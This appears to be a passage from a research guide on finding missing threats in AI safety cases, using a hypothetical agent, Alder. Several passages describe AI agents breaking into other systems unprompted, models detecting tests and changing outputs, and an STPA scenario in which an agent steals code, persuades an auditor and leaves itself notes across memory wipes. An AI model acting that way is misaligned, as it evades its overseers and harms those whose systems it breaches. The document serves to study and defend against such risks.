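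The comparison could hardly have missed malfunctions, because the repository has a subdomain for them and Northmere's list had no matching entry. It found the hidden instructions on web pages only because the repository separates attacks *on* AI systems (2.2) from attacks that *use* AI systems (4.2). If all cyber risks had been under one heading, Northmere would have marked it as covered. For political manipulation, a less careful team would have copied the old excuse about the terms of service into the table and marked the subdomain "excluded".

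Alder's break-in at another company during a legitimate task, an example from the first section, is still missing. The nearest subdomain is 7.1, which Northmere had already ticked.

The 13 exclusions deserve as much suspicion as the omissions, since any of them may wrongly dismiss a threat. Northmere left out privacy as too minor, but if Alder leaked the passwords to a power company's control system, somebody could use them to cause a disaster. Excluding a threat as "too slow" is fair only if the case expires after twelve months and nobody renews it without reviewing it. A developer with half the market could not claim that its product barely changes the industry. But the reasons are now written down, so a reviewer can challenge them.

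### Ticking a box that is too big

Subdomain 4.2 includes cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives and lethal autonomous weapons. Northmere's list covers three of these seven. It contains nothing about nuclear weapons, but the crosswalk marks 4.2 as covered, just as it would for a developer who had considered all seven. If the team had kept its separate subdomain for autonomous weapons, Northmere would at least have found a blank there.

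How much of the repository a document appears to cover depends on how broad the categories are. Across the same set of documents, the average one covers 67% of the seven domains, but the typical one covers only a third of the 24 subdomains. The figure would presumably fall again with even finer categories. A recall percentage therefore means little unless the developer also reports how broad the categories were.

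The remedy is to read the repository entries in the categories already marked as covered. Subdomain 4.2 holds about 5% of the coded entries, or roughly 75, and the three subdomains that Northmere covers hold about 250 in total. At two minutes per entry, reading those 250 would take a little over eight hours, and reading all 1,506 would take about 50. Either is a small amount of work for a company about to release a frontier model. Many entries will be duplicates or too vague to help, but reading them is the only part of a crosswalk that can find a missing pathway within a listed category.

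Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a website that makes this easier. A reader can choose a subdomain and see its catalogued risks, reported incidents and governance documents side by side, but has to draw the connections between them. Michaels et al. also warn that each incident is listed under only one domain, even when it belongs to several.

Many risks also belong in more than one subdomain, but coders filed each under the one that seemed most relevant. An entry about an AI system that hacks military hardware might be in 4.2 or 7.2, so a reader who opens only one could miss it. Cyberattacks and weapons are 4.2 in the published paper but 4.3 on the website, in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.2 is fraud, so a crosswalk should give the subdomains' full names.

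### What the repository does not contain

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that one person coded each entry, with team discussion where needed, and that nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. This matters for a crosswalk because one reader might put Alder's break-in under 7.1, as a goal that conflicts with human values, while another puts it under 7.3, as a failure to perform reliably. The second reader would find a gap where the first found none. Two people should therefore do the mapping separately and treat every disagreement as a question about the threat list.

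The team left out documents in other languages and frameworks that deal with a single sector or location, so a developer whose customers include hospitals also needs to look at lists of medical hazards. The database also has no information on how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks combine. It includes both plagiarism and pandemics, and a simple recall figure gives them the same weight. A later survey of 272 experts used the 24 subdomains to judge severity. Information on combinations is harder to add, because a crosswalk takes one subdomain at a time. Northmere might have good answers for overreliance and for faulty updates, but none for an update that fails after the dispatchers have forgotten how to work without Alder.

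Most of the documents say little about agents, which are AI systems that take actions rather than just produce text. Among the documents that state what type of AI they cover, large language models are the most common, and Slattery and colleagues name agents and multi-agent systems as neglected. Alder is an agent, so the repository is least useful for Alder's newest features.

A subtler weakness is that lists of risks borrow from one another. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 74 documents. Two of these, from 2021 and 2022, cover 13 subdomains each, and the repository's team used the 2022 paper as the starting point for the domain taxonomy. By November 2025 the 2021 paper had 1,106 citations. The team found 13 of the first 43 documents by following citations from one paper to another, so clearly many of the authors had read each other's work. More than 40 documents mention cyberattacks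 or weapons. Their authors may have thought of these risks separately, or a few may have done so and the rest copied them. The repository can't be treated as 74 independent searches, so the formula for adding searchers does not apply to it.

Northmere's safety staff have probably read the same papers too, in which case the crosswalk will agree with them for the wrong reason.

Finally, the repository contains only published risks. It won't include a flaw that a rival company found last month in private testing, or a route to a biological weapon that a careful researcher decided not to describe.

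### Finer catalogues, and another place to start

A developer can make up for broad categories by adding a narrower catalogue wherever its system is most exposed. The best known is probably MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. It lists attackers' aims, such as gaining access or stealing data, and the techniques used for each. These techniques include poisoning a model's training data and hiding instructions in material the model will read. With ATLAS, Northmere could replace the single line for subdomain 2.2 with dozens of specific questions. But because every entry starts from an attacker, ATLAS is no help with the faulty update and little help with what Alder might do unprompted.

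Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers agents in much more detail than subdomain 7.6. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and describes conditions that make these more likely, such as feedback loops and agents that lack information about one another. In one example, driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. Although all the models had the goal of clearing a path, they blocked the traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Each might have passed a safety test by itself. Northmere's entry for 7.6, "copies of Alder set off a chain of failures", seems to lack detail by comparison.

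Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is closer to what a safety case needs, because it traces pathways to six severe risks. It treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Northmere's third entry, Alder acting against its operators, seems to have been written with only the sudden version in mind. A comparison with the 24 subdomains would not have revealed this, because 7.1 was already ticked.

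| Catalogue | Where it is strong | What Northmere could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | Whole categories, from discrimination to loss of control | Pathways inside a ticked subdomain |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking an AI system | Accidents, and most harm without an attacker |
| Hammond and colleagues | Failures among interacting agents | Anything a single system does alone |
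| Chin | Pathways to six catastrophic risks | Severe harm outside the six |

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object to relying on "commonly cited hazards" at all. In their method, the assessor starts from the system, listing its capabilities, the subjects it knows about and the things its environment lets it do, then works forwards from each to possible harm. Northmere would write down that Alder can operate a customer's software, then ask what could go wrong with accounting software, a hospital's booking system or the controls of a water plant. This could turn up a threat that nobody has published, which no crosswalk can do, but it relies more on the assessors' imagination. Using both methods may help because each could catch threats that the other misses.

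### What a clean crosswalk is worth

The repository's creators intended it for finding gaps. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, one of the creators, calls it a checklist and says that the team will use it to identify shortcomings in how organisations respond. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the MIT team and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including the repository's categories of AI risk. This shows that sorting documents into these categories is practical, but a blank in the resulting table doesn't necessarily mark a dangerous omission.

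METR's comparison of company policies comes close to a small crosswalk for developers' own frameworks. Most of the policies would leave much of subdomain 4.1 blank because they do not cover persuasion or manipulation. The companies and their critics disagree about whether those blanks matter. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the repository as a checklist, but they report no trial measuring how often it catches missing threats.

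Without a measured figure, Northmere can at least use different detection probabilities for different kinds of omission. Suppose 30 out of 100 threat lists like its own omit something material. Ten of these omit a category that the repository names. The other 20 omit a pathway inside a listed category, or something that nobody has published. Suppose also that a crosswalk catches 80% of the missing categories and 10% of the other omissions. It would then find omissions in eight of the first ten lists and two of the other 20, and the remaining 90 lists would pass. Of those, 20 (22%) would still have a material omission, compared with 30% before the check.

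These numbers are guesses, but the imbalance is probably real. Eighteen of the 20 remaining omissions are pathways or unpublished threats. Comparing the list with a second broad catalogue, however large, would mostly repeat the search for the other two, which are missing categories.

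## What do international scientific reports and regulators' lists add?

Official lists of AI risks are much shorter than the AI Risk Repository and, unlike the Repository, include a risk only if a committee agrees to add it. A developer who ignores a listed risk may have to explain why to a regulator.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The best-known scientific list is in the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. According to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and a panel nominated by more than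 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had the final say and accepted the comments they thought appropriate.

It is less clear who decided what to leave out. Bengio and colleagues say the panel gave only technical feedback, while IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, says the panel also shapes the report's scope. A decision about scope can remove a whole category of risk. The reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they have an interest in which risks the report treats as serious.

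The 2026 edition has eight sections on risks. Four are about malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are about malfunctions (unreliability and loss of control), and two are about effects on society (jobs and human autonomy).

Bengio and colleagues write that the chapter covering these eight risks is "not an exhaustive survey of AI risks", that its three groups may overlap or leave things out, and that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely. They also name gaps in the evidence for individual risks. For loss of control, one gap is the lack of detailed threat modelling, so a developer won't find a full set of pathways there.

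### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

The first edition, from January 2025, had 13 sections on risks. The 2026 edition keeps seven of them under the same or similar titles but has no section on the other six: bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, the global divide in AI research, and market concentration with its "single points of failure". It adds one section, on human autonomy, which covers people who lose the habit of thinking critically because they rely on AI and people who become dependent on chatbot companions.

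Some sections also changed scope. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer have control. The section on loss of control now covers only the active kind, and the section on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind. The section on manipulation has expanded from the manipulation of public opinion to influence in general, including unintended influence.

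The 2026 edition dropped the six sections because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. Anyone who treated that edition as a complete list would miss risks that remain, such as those to privacy.

The most serious loss for Northmere is the section on single points of failure, because that heading almost exactly described the threat Northmere had forgotten, a faulty update that disables hospitals. The nearest section in the 2026 edition is on reliability and mainly covers fabricated facts, bad code, poor advice and agents that make mistakes. A careful reader might still think of the hospital threat after reading it, but would have less help than a year earlier.

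The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers some of what the report dropped after its 2025 edition. The seven domains in the panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, include the environment, human rights and child safety. A developer who wants the scope of the 2025 edition therefore has to read both documents or keep using that edition.

### The lag that a safety case inherits

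The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026 (International AI Safety Report, 2026) and uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was already about two months old. If the next edition comes out in February 2027 with a similar cut-off, a finding published in early December 2025 will appear in it about 14 months after publication. For findings published evenly over the year, the average delay is about eight months.

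A safety case adds further delay. If Northmere signs its case in October 2026, relying on the February edition, and then sells Alder for twelve months, the report's evidence will be at least 22 months old by the end of that period.

The evidence in these reports can go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. On 29 January 2026, five days before their report came out, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Over ten months, task length would grow about 2.7-fold at the slower rate and about 11-fold at the faster one. METR has since corrected some of the figures behind its estimate, and neither trend is certain to continue. But if Northmere dismissed a threat because agents couldn't yet work for long enough, it would need to reconsider that threat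 well before the report's next edition.

It may take far longer for a risk to get its own section in the report than for a finding to first appear there. Weidinger and colleagues, whose taxonomy the repository's team later adapted, warned in December 2021 that people might rely too much on chatbots that seem human. The report's section on human autonomy came just over four years later, though its first edition had already discussed passive loss of control. Part of that delay was unavoidable because the report didn't exist in 2021.

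The report can also be fast. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues published transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 model considered whether it was being tested. In October, a short "key update" to the International AI Safety Report warned that models can detect tests and change their outputs. The full edition reproduced some of the transcripts the following February, less than five months after they first appeared. Earlier studies had found similar behaviour, so the true lag was longer. A second update (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) followed in November. It dealt with safeguards and risk management, so it would be less useful for finding missing threats.

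Short documents on a single subject can be published even faster. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About ten weeks later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

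Bengio and colleagues had already described the same three conditions in February, but they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. The two documents don't flatly contradict each other, because the February report reserves "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the panel's definition is looser. Still, the February assessment was out of date by the summer, and a developer could no longer have relied on it to dismiss the threat. Northmere should check the date of any assessment it borrows, even when the threat category is still sound.

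### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a way to meet those duties in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but those that do must follow a set process to identify "systemic" risks:

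1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The company must take into account general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones (including serious incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
2. Analyse the nature of each risk and where it comes from.
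3. Decide which of these risks are systemic.
4. Add four risks whatever the earlier steps produce: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. Write scenarios for every systemic risk identified.

The five types are broad, but the Code also gives examples. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) highlights major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The company must go through the process before it releases a model or makes a significant update, and CSET explains that it must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. According to the law firm BCLP, the company must also send the AI Office a report covering its risk identification before putting the model on the market.

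If Northmere compared its original three threats with the Code's four compulsory risks, it would find that harmful manipulation was missing. Northmere had dismissed that risk by pointing to its terms of service. Most of the company policies that METR compared also leave it out.

The examples under the five types would help too, since "major accidents" and "critical sectors" both suggest the faulty update. Step 5 goes further than comparing categories, because a scenario has to describe how the harm happens, and that description may reveal an omitted pathway.

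Step 2 may be the most useful for an agent like Alder. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that European rules direct attention to a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). They find that company frameworks pay more attention to capabilities than to affordances and the setting in which people use the model. One of Alder's affordances is that it reads web pages and then acts in a customer's software. An analyst who writes that down can easily go on to ask what happens if a page contains instructions from a criminal.

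The word "systemic" has different meanings in these documents, which can mislead anyone who compares them. In the AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread use across society, such as job losses. Cyberattacks are therefore a systemic risk in the Code but not in the Safety Report.

### NIST's twelve risks and California's definition

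The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) in July 2024. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including information about weapons, invented facts, privacy, bias, environmental harm, information security, and "human-AI configuration", which covers overreliance on AI and emotional attachment to it. The information security entry describes attackers hiding instructions in material that a model will retrieve, a pathway that Northmere had missed.

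The profile has no entry for loss of control. NIST included only risks that had empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That was reasonable for a document for ordinary organisations in 2024, but a frontier developer who relied on the list would miss one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

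- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item covers Alder's unprompted break-in at another company, which Northmere's crosswalk missed. But if a criminal directs Alder through a cyberattack step by step, the attack arguably falls outside the definition, because a human is overseeing the work. The law doesn't cover the faulty update either, since a breakdown is neither a crime nor an escape.

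California's threshold for deaths is also lower than Northmere's. An accident that killed 60 people would fall below Northmere's threshold of 100, but California would count it if the model had done one of the three things on the list.

| Threat | Safety Report 2026 | EU Code | NIST AI 600-1 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Own section | Compulsory | Own entry | Named |
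| Cyberattacks that criminals direct | Own section | Compulsory | Under information security | Arguably outside |
| Alder breaks into another company unprompted | Nearest is reliability | Under cyber offence or loss of control | No entry | Named |
| Mass political manipulation | Own section | Compulsory | Under information integrity | Not named |
| Faulty update disables hospitals | Nearest is reliability | Among the wider examples | No entry of its own | Not named |
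| Dispatchers can no longer work without Alder | Nearest is human autonomy | Nearest is critical sectors | Under human-AI configuration | Not named |

All four lists clearly name the threat only in the first row, and Northmere already had that one. The comparison is worthwhile because the lists differ. The European and Californian lists each include something that Northmere overlooked, and neither list would have been enough alone.

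### A minimum, and why it can't be more than that

A developer could use these lists as a minimum, answering every relevant entry or giving a reason for leaving it out. It could also use them as evidence that no other threats exist, but that use depends on different facts.

The lists work well as a minimum. When a risk has its own section in the Safety Report, a large group of experts has examined the evidence and thought it worth a government's attention. The risk may still not apply to Alder, but Northmere then has to explain why. The evidence also makes a poor reason for leaving a risk out harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with almost 77,000 participants in which conversations with AI models shifted people's views on policy issues by 12 percentage points. Northmere could use the same report to reply that manipulation by AI isn't yet widespread outside the laboratory.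 Unlike an appeal to its terms of service, that would at least be an argument about the size of the threat.

Regulators' lists also give a reviewer's concerns legitimacy. A reviewer who raises a threat of her own may have to persuade the developer that it deserves time, but that discussion is much shorter if she can point to an entry in a code the company has signed.

The lists can't show that no other threats exist, because none of their compilers both searched for every threat and kept all those they found. Bengio and colleagues restricted their report to emerging risks, NIST left out speculative ones, and California's legislators defined the cases that a particular law should cover. A threat can be absent because it is harmless, too new, too speculative, or somebody else's responsibility. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that risk taxonomies may give a misleading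 sense of completeness when they are based on little data.

Under the Code, a company must first compile a list of risks longer than the four compulsory ones. This suggests that other risks can matter too, and supports treating the four as a minimum.

Entries can also disappear from a list through negotiation. The chairs of the Code's working groups published the *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and asked participants for written comments. That draft named six systemic risks, and the final version has four. The use of AI to automate AI research became part of loss of control, and large-scale discrimination moved to the wider examples. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs say they revised its commitments after comments on the second draft. The chairs of the safety chapter say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu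 that they were independent experts and worked on the chapter for nine months. There may have been good technical reasons for moving both risks, but the length of a list that has been through several rounds of comment partly reflects what the participants would accept.

Agreement between official lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the United Nations panel and chaired one of the Code's working groups. Of the nine chairs and vice-chairs credited on the Code's safety chapter, at least four also appear in the Safety Report as chair, adviser or reviewer. This overlap probably improves both documents, but it also makes them more likely to miss the same threats, as with the repository's documents.

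In the last section's example, 90 threat lists passed a repository crosswalk, but 20 of them still had a material omission, usually of a kind that official lists also tend to miss. If checking against all four official lists exposed two of those 20, then 88 threat lists would pass and 18 of them would still have an omission. The chance that a passing list has a material omission would fall from 22% to about 20%.

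## What do structured expert workshops find, and what do they miss?

After a threat list like Northmere's has been checked using the crosswalk and the official lists, most of the remaining omissions are pathways that no catalogue describes. The usual way to think of them is to bring several experts together.

In a structured workshop, a leader takes the team through a description of the system piece by piece, asking the same set of questions about each piece. The team therefore spends time on parts that nobody finds interesting, which an open brainstorm could miss because people suggest whatever occurs to them and stop when they run out of ideas. If someone takes good notes, an outsider can later see which questions the team considered.

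### Guide words, what-ifs and imagined disasters

The best-known structured workshop is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, describe the classical version, in which engineers from several disciplines work from firm engineering drawings under an independent leader. The team repeats four steps:

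1. Pick one part of the design, such as a pipe, and state what it should do.
2. Combine a guide word, such as "no", "less" or "reverse", with a property such as flow. "No" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow".
3. Ask what could cause the deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist.
4. Write down the answer and any action, then take the next guide word.

Structured expert workshops are slow. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes a HAZOP of one part of an offshore oil project in which 12 full-time participants spent eight days reviewing 71 drawings and made 46 recommendations.

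Northmere could try the method on one step of Alder's work, in which Alder reads a web page and then acts in a customer's software:

| Guide word | Deviation | Threat it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | Alder does not act | Ambulance dispatch stops during an outage |
| More | Alder repeats an action thousands of times | Alder floods a payment system with orders |
| As well as | Alder takes in instructions as well as information | Criminals hide commands in the page |
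| Other than | Alder acts on a system other than the customer's | Alder breaks into another company |

The last row is the threat that Northmere's crosswalk missed. But a tired team could answer "other than" with "Alder opens the wrong spreadsheet" and move on. Rushton and colleagues make the same point about chemical plants, where the guide words generate a nearly complete set of deviations, but spotting the hazard behind each one depends on the skill of the team's members and leader. Some guide words are so broad that few teams explore them fully.

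Hazard identification (HAZID) workshops and structured what-if sessions use coarser prompts. The leader divides the system into a few large areas and reads from a list of topics, such as loss of power, sabotage or staff changes. Participants respond with "what if" questions. For Alder, someone might ask what happens if two customers' copies of the model start negotiating with each other. A team can hold these sessions before the design is finished. Turner describes a two-day HAZID workshop on equipment for subsea oil-well emergencies, in which 18 or 19 people worked mostly from preliminary procedures and layout drawings.

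In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the leader asks the team to imagine that a year has passed and their project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all. The team then changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can predict it without seeming disloyal.

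Klein supports the pre-mortem by citing experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. People gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, and it made little difference whether they placed it in the past or the future. The experiments did not test whether those reasons came true, so they support the idea that a pre-mortem produces a longer list, but not that the extra entries are real threats.

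### STPA on an AI company's own agent

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the most elaborate of these methods. It treats accidents as failures of control, in which a person, team, program or AI agent gives the wrong command or fails to give the right one.

Mylius tried STPA on a scenario from a safety case sketched by Korbak and colleagues in 2025. An AI company uses an AI agent for its own research, doesn't know whether to trust it, and worries that it will smuggle out secret code. One fragment of the analysis goes like this:

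1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is theft of the company's intellectual property. One of the 18 hazards is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders.
2. **Control structure.** A diagram shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The "blue team", which runs the safeguards, can shut the agent down.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how each command could cause harm if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong time. One answer for the shutdown command is that the blue team delays it after an attempted theft.
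4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why that would happen. Perhaps the blue team notices the attempt but lets the agent finish an urgent project, in the belief that extra monitoring is enough. Perhaps it also lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent tries again and gets the code out.

No component has failed in this scenario. The monitor detected the attempt and the off switch would have worked, so a test of either would have given a good result. The cyber template in the first section also relies on an off switch, and Goemans and colleagues worried that a developer would have commercial reasons not to use it. The STPA fragment makes that worry specific enough for a reviewer to check, with details such as who may order a shutdown and who may cancel it.

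Mylius found other scenarios of this kind. In one, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve malicious code, which requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a way for the agent to contact them. In another, the agent's memory is wiped between tasks, but it leaves itself notes in ordinary files.

The method takes a lot of work. Mylius numbers the commands in his example up to at least 24, so the third stage alone involves nearly a hundred questions, and each answer can lead to several scenarios. He argues that the workload is manageable because a company can start with one threat and one or two analysts. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The analysts also need details from people who know the system well, because errors in the diagram lead to wrong answers. An outside reviewer might struggle to get those details.

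STPA is better at finding omitted pathways than omitted categories. Mylius assumes that a threat model already exists and takes his hazards from it. If Northmere did the same with its original three threats, the analysis would describe in detail how Alder might act against its operators but would not cover hospitals. Northmere would do better to start from the loss "at least 100 people die" and draw every command that could contribute to it. One such command is "install the update", and considering what happens if every hospital receives it at the same moment would reveal the threat that Northmere omitted.

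Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found his scenarios, and he didn't run another method on the same system for comparison. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence that STPA is better than a good brainstorm.

### What happens when somebody counts

People have used these workshops for decades but have rarely measured how well they work. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, observed that critics often called safety analyses incomplete without a sound basis for saying so, because hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically.

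Some of the clearest figures come from construction, where contractors write "method statements" describing how they will do a job and what could go wrong. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, compared the method statements from three British projects with the hazards that the contractors should have identified from existing knowledge. At best, the contractors identified 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction work. No more than 6.7% of the method statements covered every hazard.

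The first and last figures are compatible. If a job has 25 hazards and the writer independently has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Similarly, a team with a 90% chance of finding each threat to a safety case is doing well, but will probably still miss some.

These figures don't transfer directly to a threat workshop. Method statements are documents that may have been written without a workshop. The hazards were also already known to the industry, which should make them easier to identify than a new threat from an AI agent. Carter and Smith were presenting software to help contractors identify more hazards, so low scores suited their argument.

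The best evidence on how much teams differ comes from ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven experienced teams analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001 (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents. They also visited the site once, for two days (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). Each team then chose its own way of looking for hazards, and the methods included HAZOP, a structured what-if session and national checklists.

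All seven teams identified the most important accidents, such as the rupture of a large tank, but their lists differed substantially in detail. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues explain in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method and that each team selected some scenarios that others did not.

This is encouraging for severe and familiar hazards, since anyone who studies an ammonia tank will think of it bursting. But "the most important accidents" were those that the participants judged important, so a severe accident that all seven teams overlooked would have gone unnoticed. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the agreement would be misleading as a guide to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and preventive measures.

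The teams disagreed far more about likelihood. One estimate was that a truck's connection to the unloading arm would break about once in 500 years, and another was about once in seven million years, a ratio of 14,000. The six teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, but a team that discards everything below a fixed probability could still drop a threat that another team would keep. The teams also meant different things by "likely" and "catastrophic". In a safety case, such disagreements can lead people to wrongly dismiss threats.

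Teams that use the same method can still get different results. *Four perspectives on safety analysis* compares reports by four Nordic companies on the same system. When two companies chose the same method, they applied it differently and concentrated on different parts of the system. Even when they found the same problem, they described it in different terms. Such differences make findings hard to match, which is why capture-recapture estimates are hard to trust.

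Another test is to check whether the earlier analysis identified accidents that happened later. Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* uses 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank to evaluate HAZOP and three other methods. The dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* also checks safety analyses against real accidents. It concludes that the analyses provide a lot of useful information but have obvious gaps in the causes they identify. It attributes many of the omissions to the search procedures, including HAZOP's, so more effort from the team would not fix those.

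Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that runs HAZOPs, is more positive. It claims that when teams meet its conditions, their reports already include the accidents that later happen. When an accident is missing, the firm says, the reason is usually that the client refused to let the team analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The firm has an interest in blaming its clients. But Rushton and colleagues, who surveyed ten offshore operators for a study commissioned by the British safety regulator, also thought some companies' procedures handled these unusual operations badly.

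Tests against past accidents can make a method look better than it is. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on STPA for five months. They found defects and judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warn of hindsight bias in judgements like this, because events look obvious once they have happened. A fairer test would give analysts only the information available before the accident.

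*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, a 2022 ergonomics study, measured how consistently the same person applied STPA on different occasions and how well the results matched a reference. It used signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as hits, so an analyst gains nothing by listing everything imaginable. The study compared STPA with two other methods based on systems thinking, so it does not show whether STPA finds more than HAZOP or an ordinary discussion.

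### Why people should write before they talk

Psychologists have much better evidence about brainstorming than engineers have about HAZOP. The usual experiment compares a group that talks together with the same number of people working alone for the same amount of time. The experimenters pool the ideas of the people who worked alone and remove duplicates before making the comparison.

In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments comparing brainstorming groups with people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. There was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two. Diehl and Stroebe then ran experiments to find out why groups produced fewer ideas. Most of the gap came from having to wait for a turn to speak. Making less effort in a group and worrying about looking foolish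 explained little of it.

They showed this by putting participants in separate rooms, with lights that indicated when someone else was talking. Participants who had to stay silent until the others had finished produced far fewer ideas than those who were free to ignore the lights. So waiting reduced the number of ideas even when people weren't in the same room. Someone who is waiting may forget an idea or decide that it isn't worth saying.

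Group discussion can waste time because only one person speaks at a time. Eight people who talk for half an hour share 30 minutes of speaking time, but they would have four hours of working time if they spent that half hour writing separately.

In the experiments, people with similar knowledge thought of answers to everyday questions, whereas a threat workshop brings together people who know different things. A biologist who hears how Alder orders supplies might think of a pathway that neither she nor the software engineer would have found alone. This is a good reason to hold a discussion, but participants can still write down their ideas first.

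Participants who write alone also search for threats independently at first. Once a senior person says that the real danger is cyberattacks, the others may think of more cyberattacks rather than other kinds of threat. A Delphi panel protects against this influence by keeping answers anonymous.

### A model without a blueprint

A HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended. It can recognise "too much flow" because a drawing specifies the right amount. Alder has no such specification, because its customers can ask it to write a sermon or run a warehouse, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

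Safety standards expect a developer to set out the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues identify anticipating misuse as an open problem. They consider the methods for it immature, and find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

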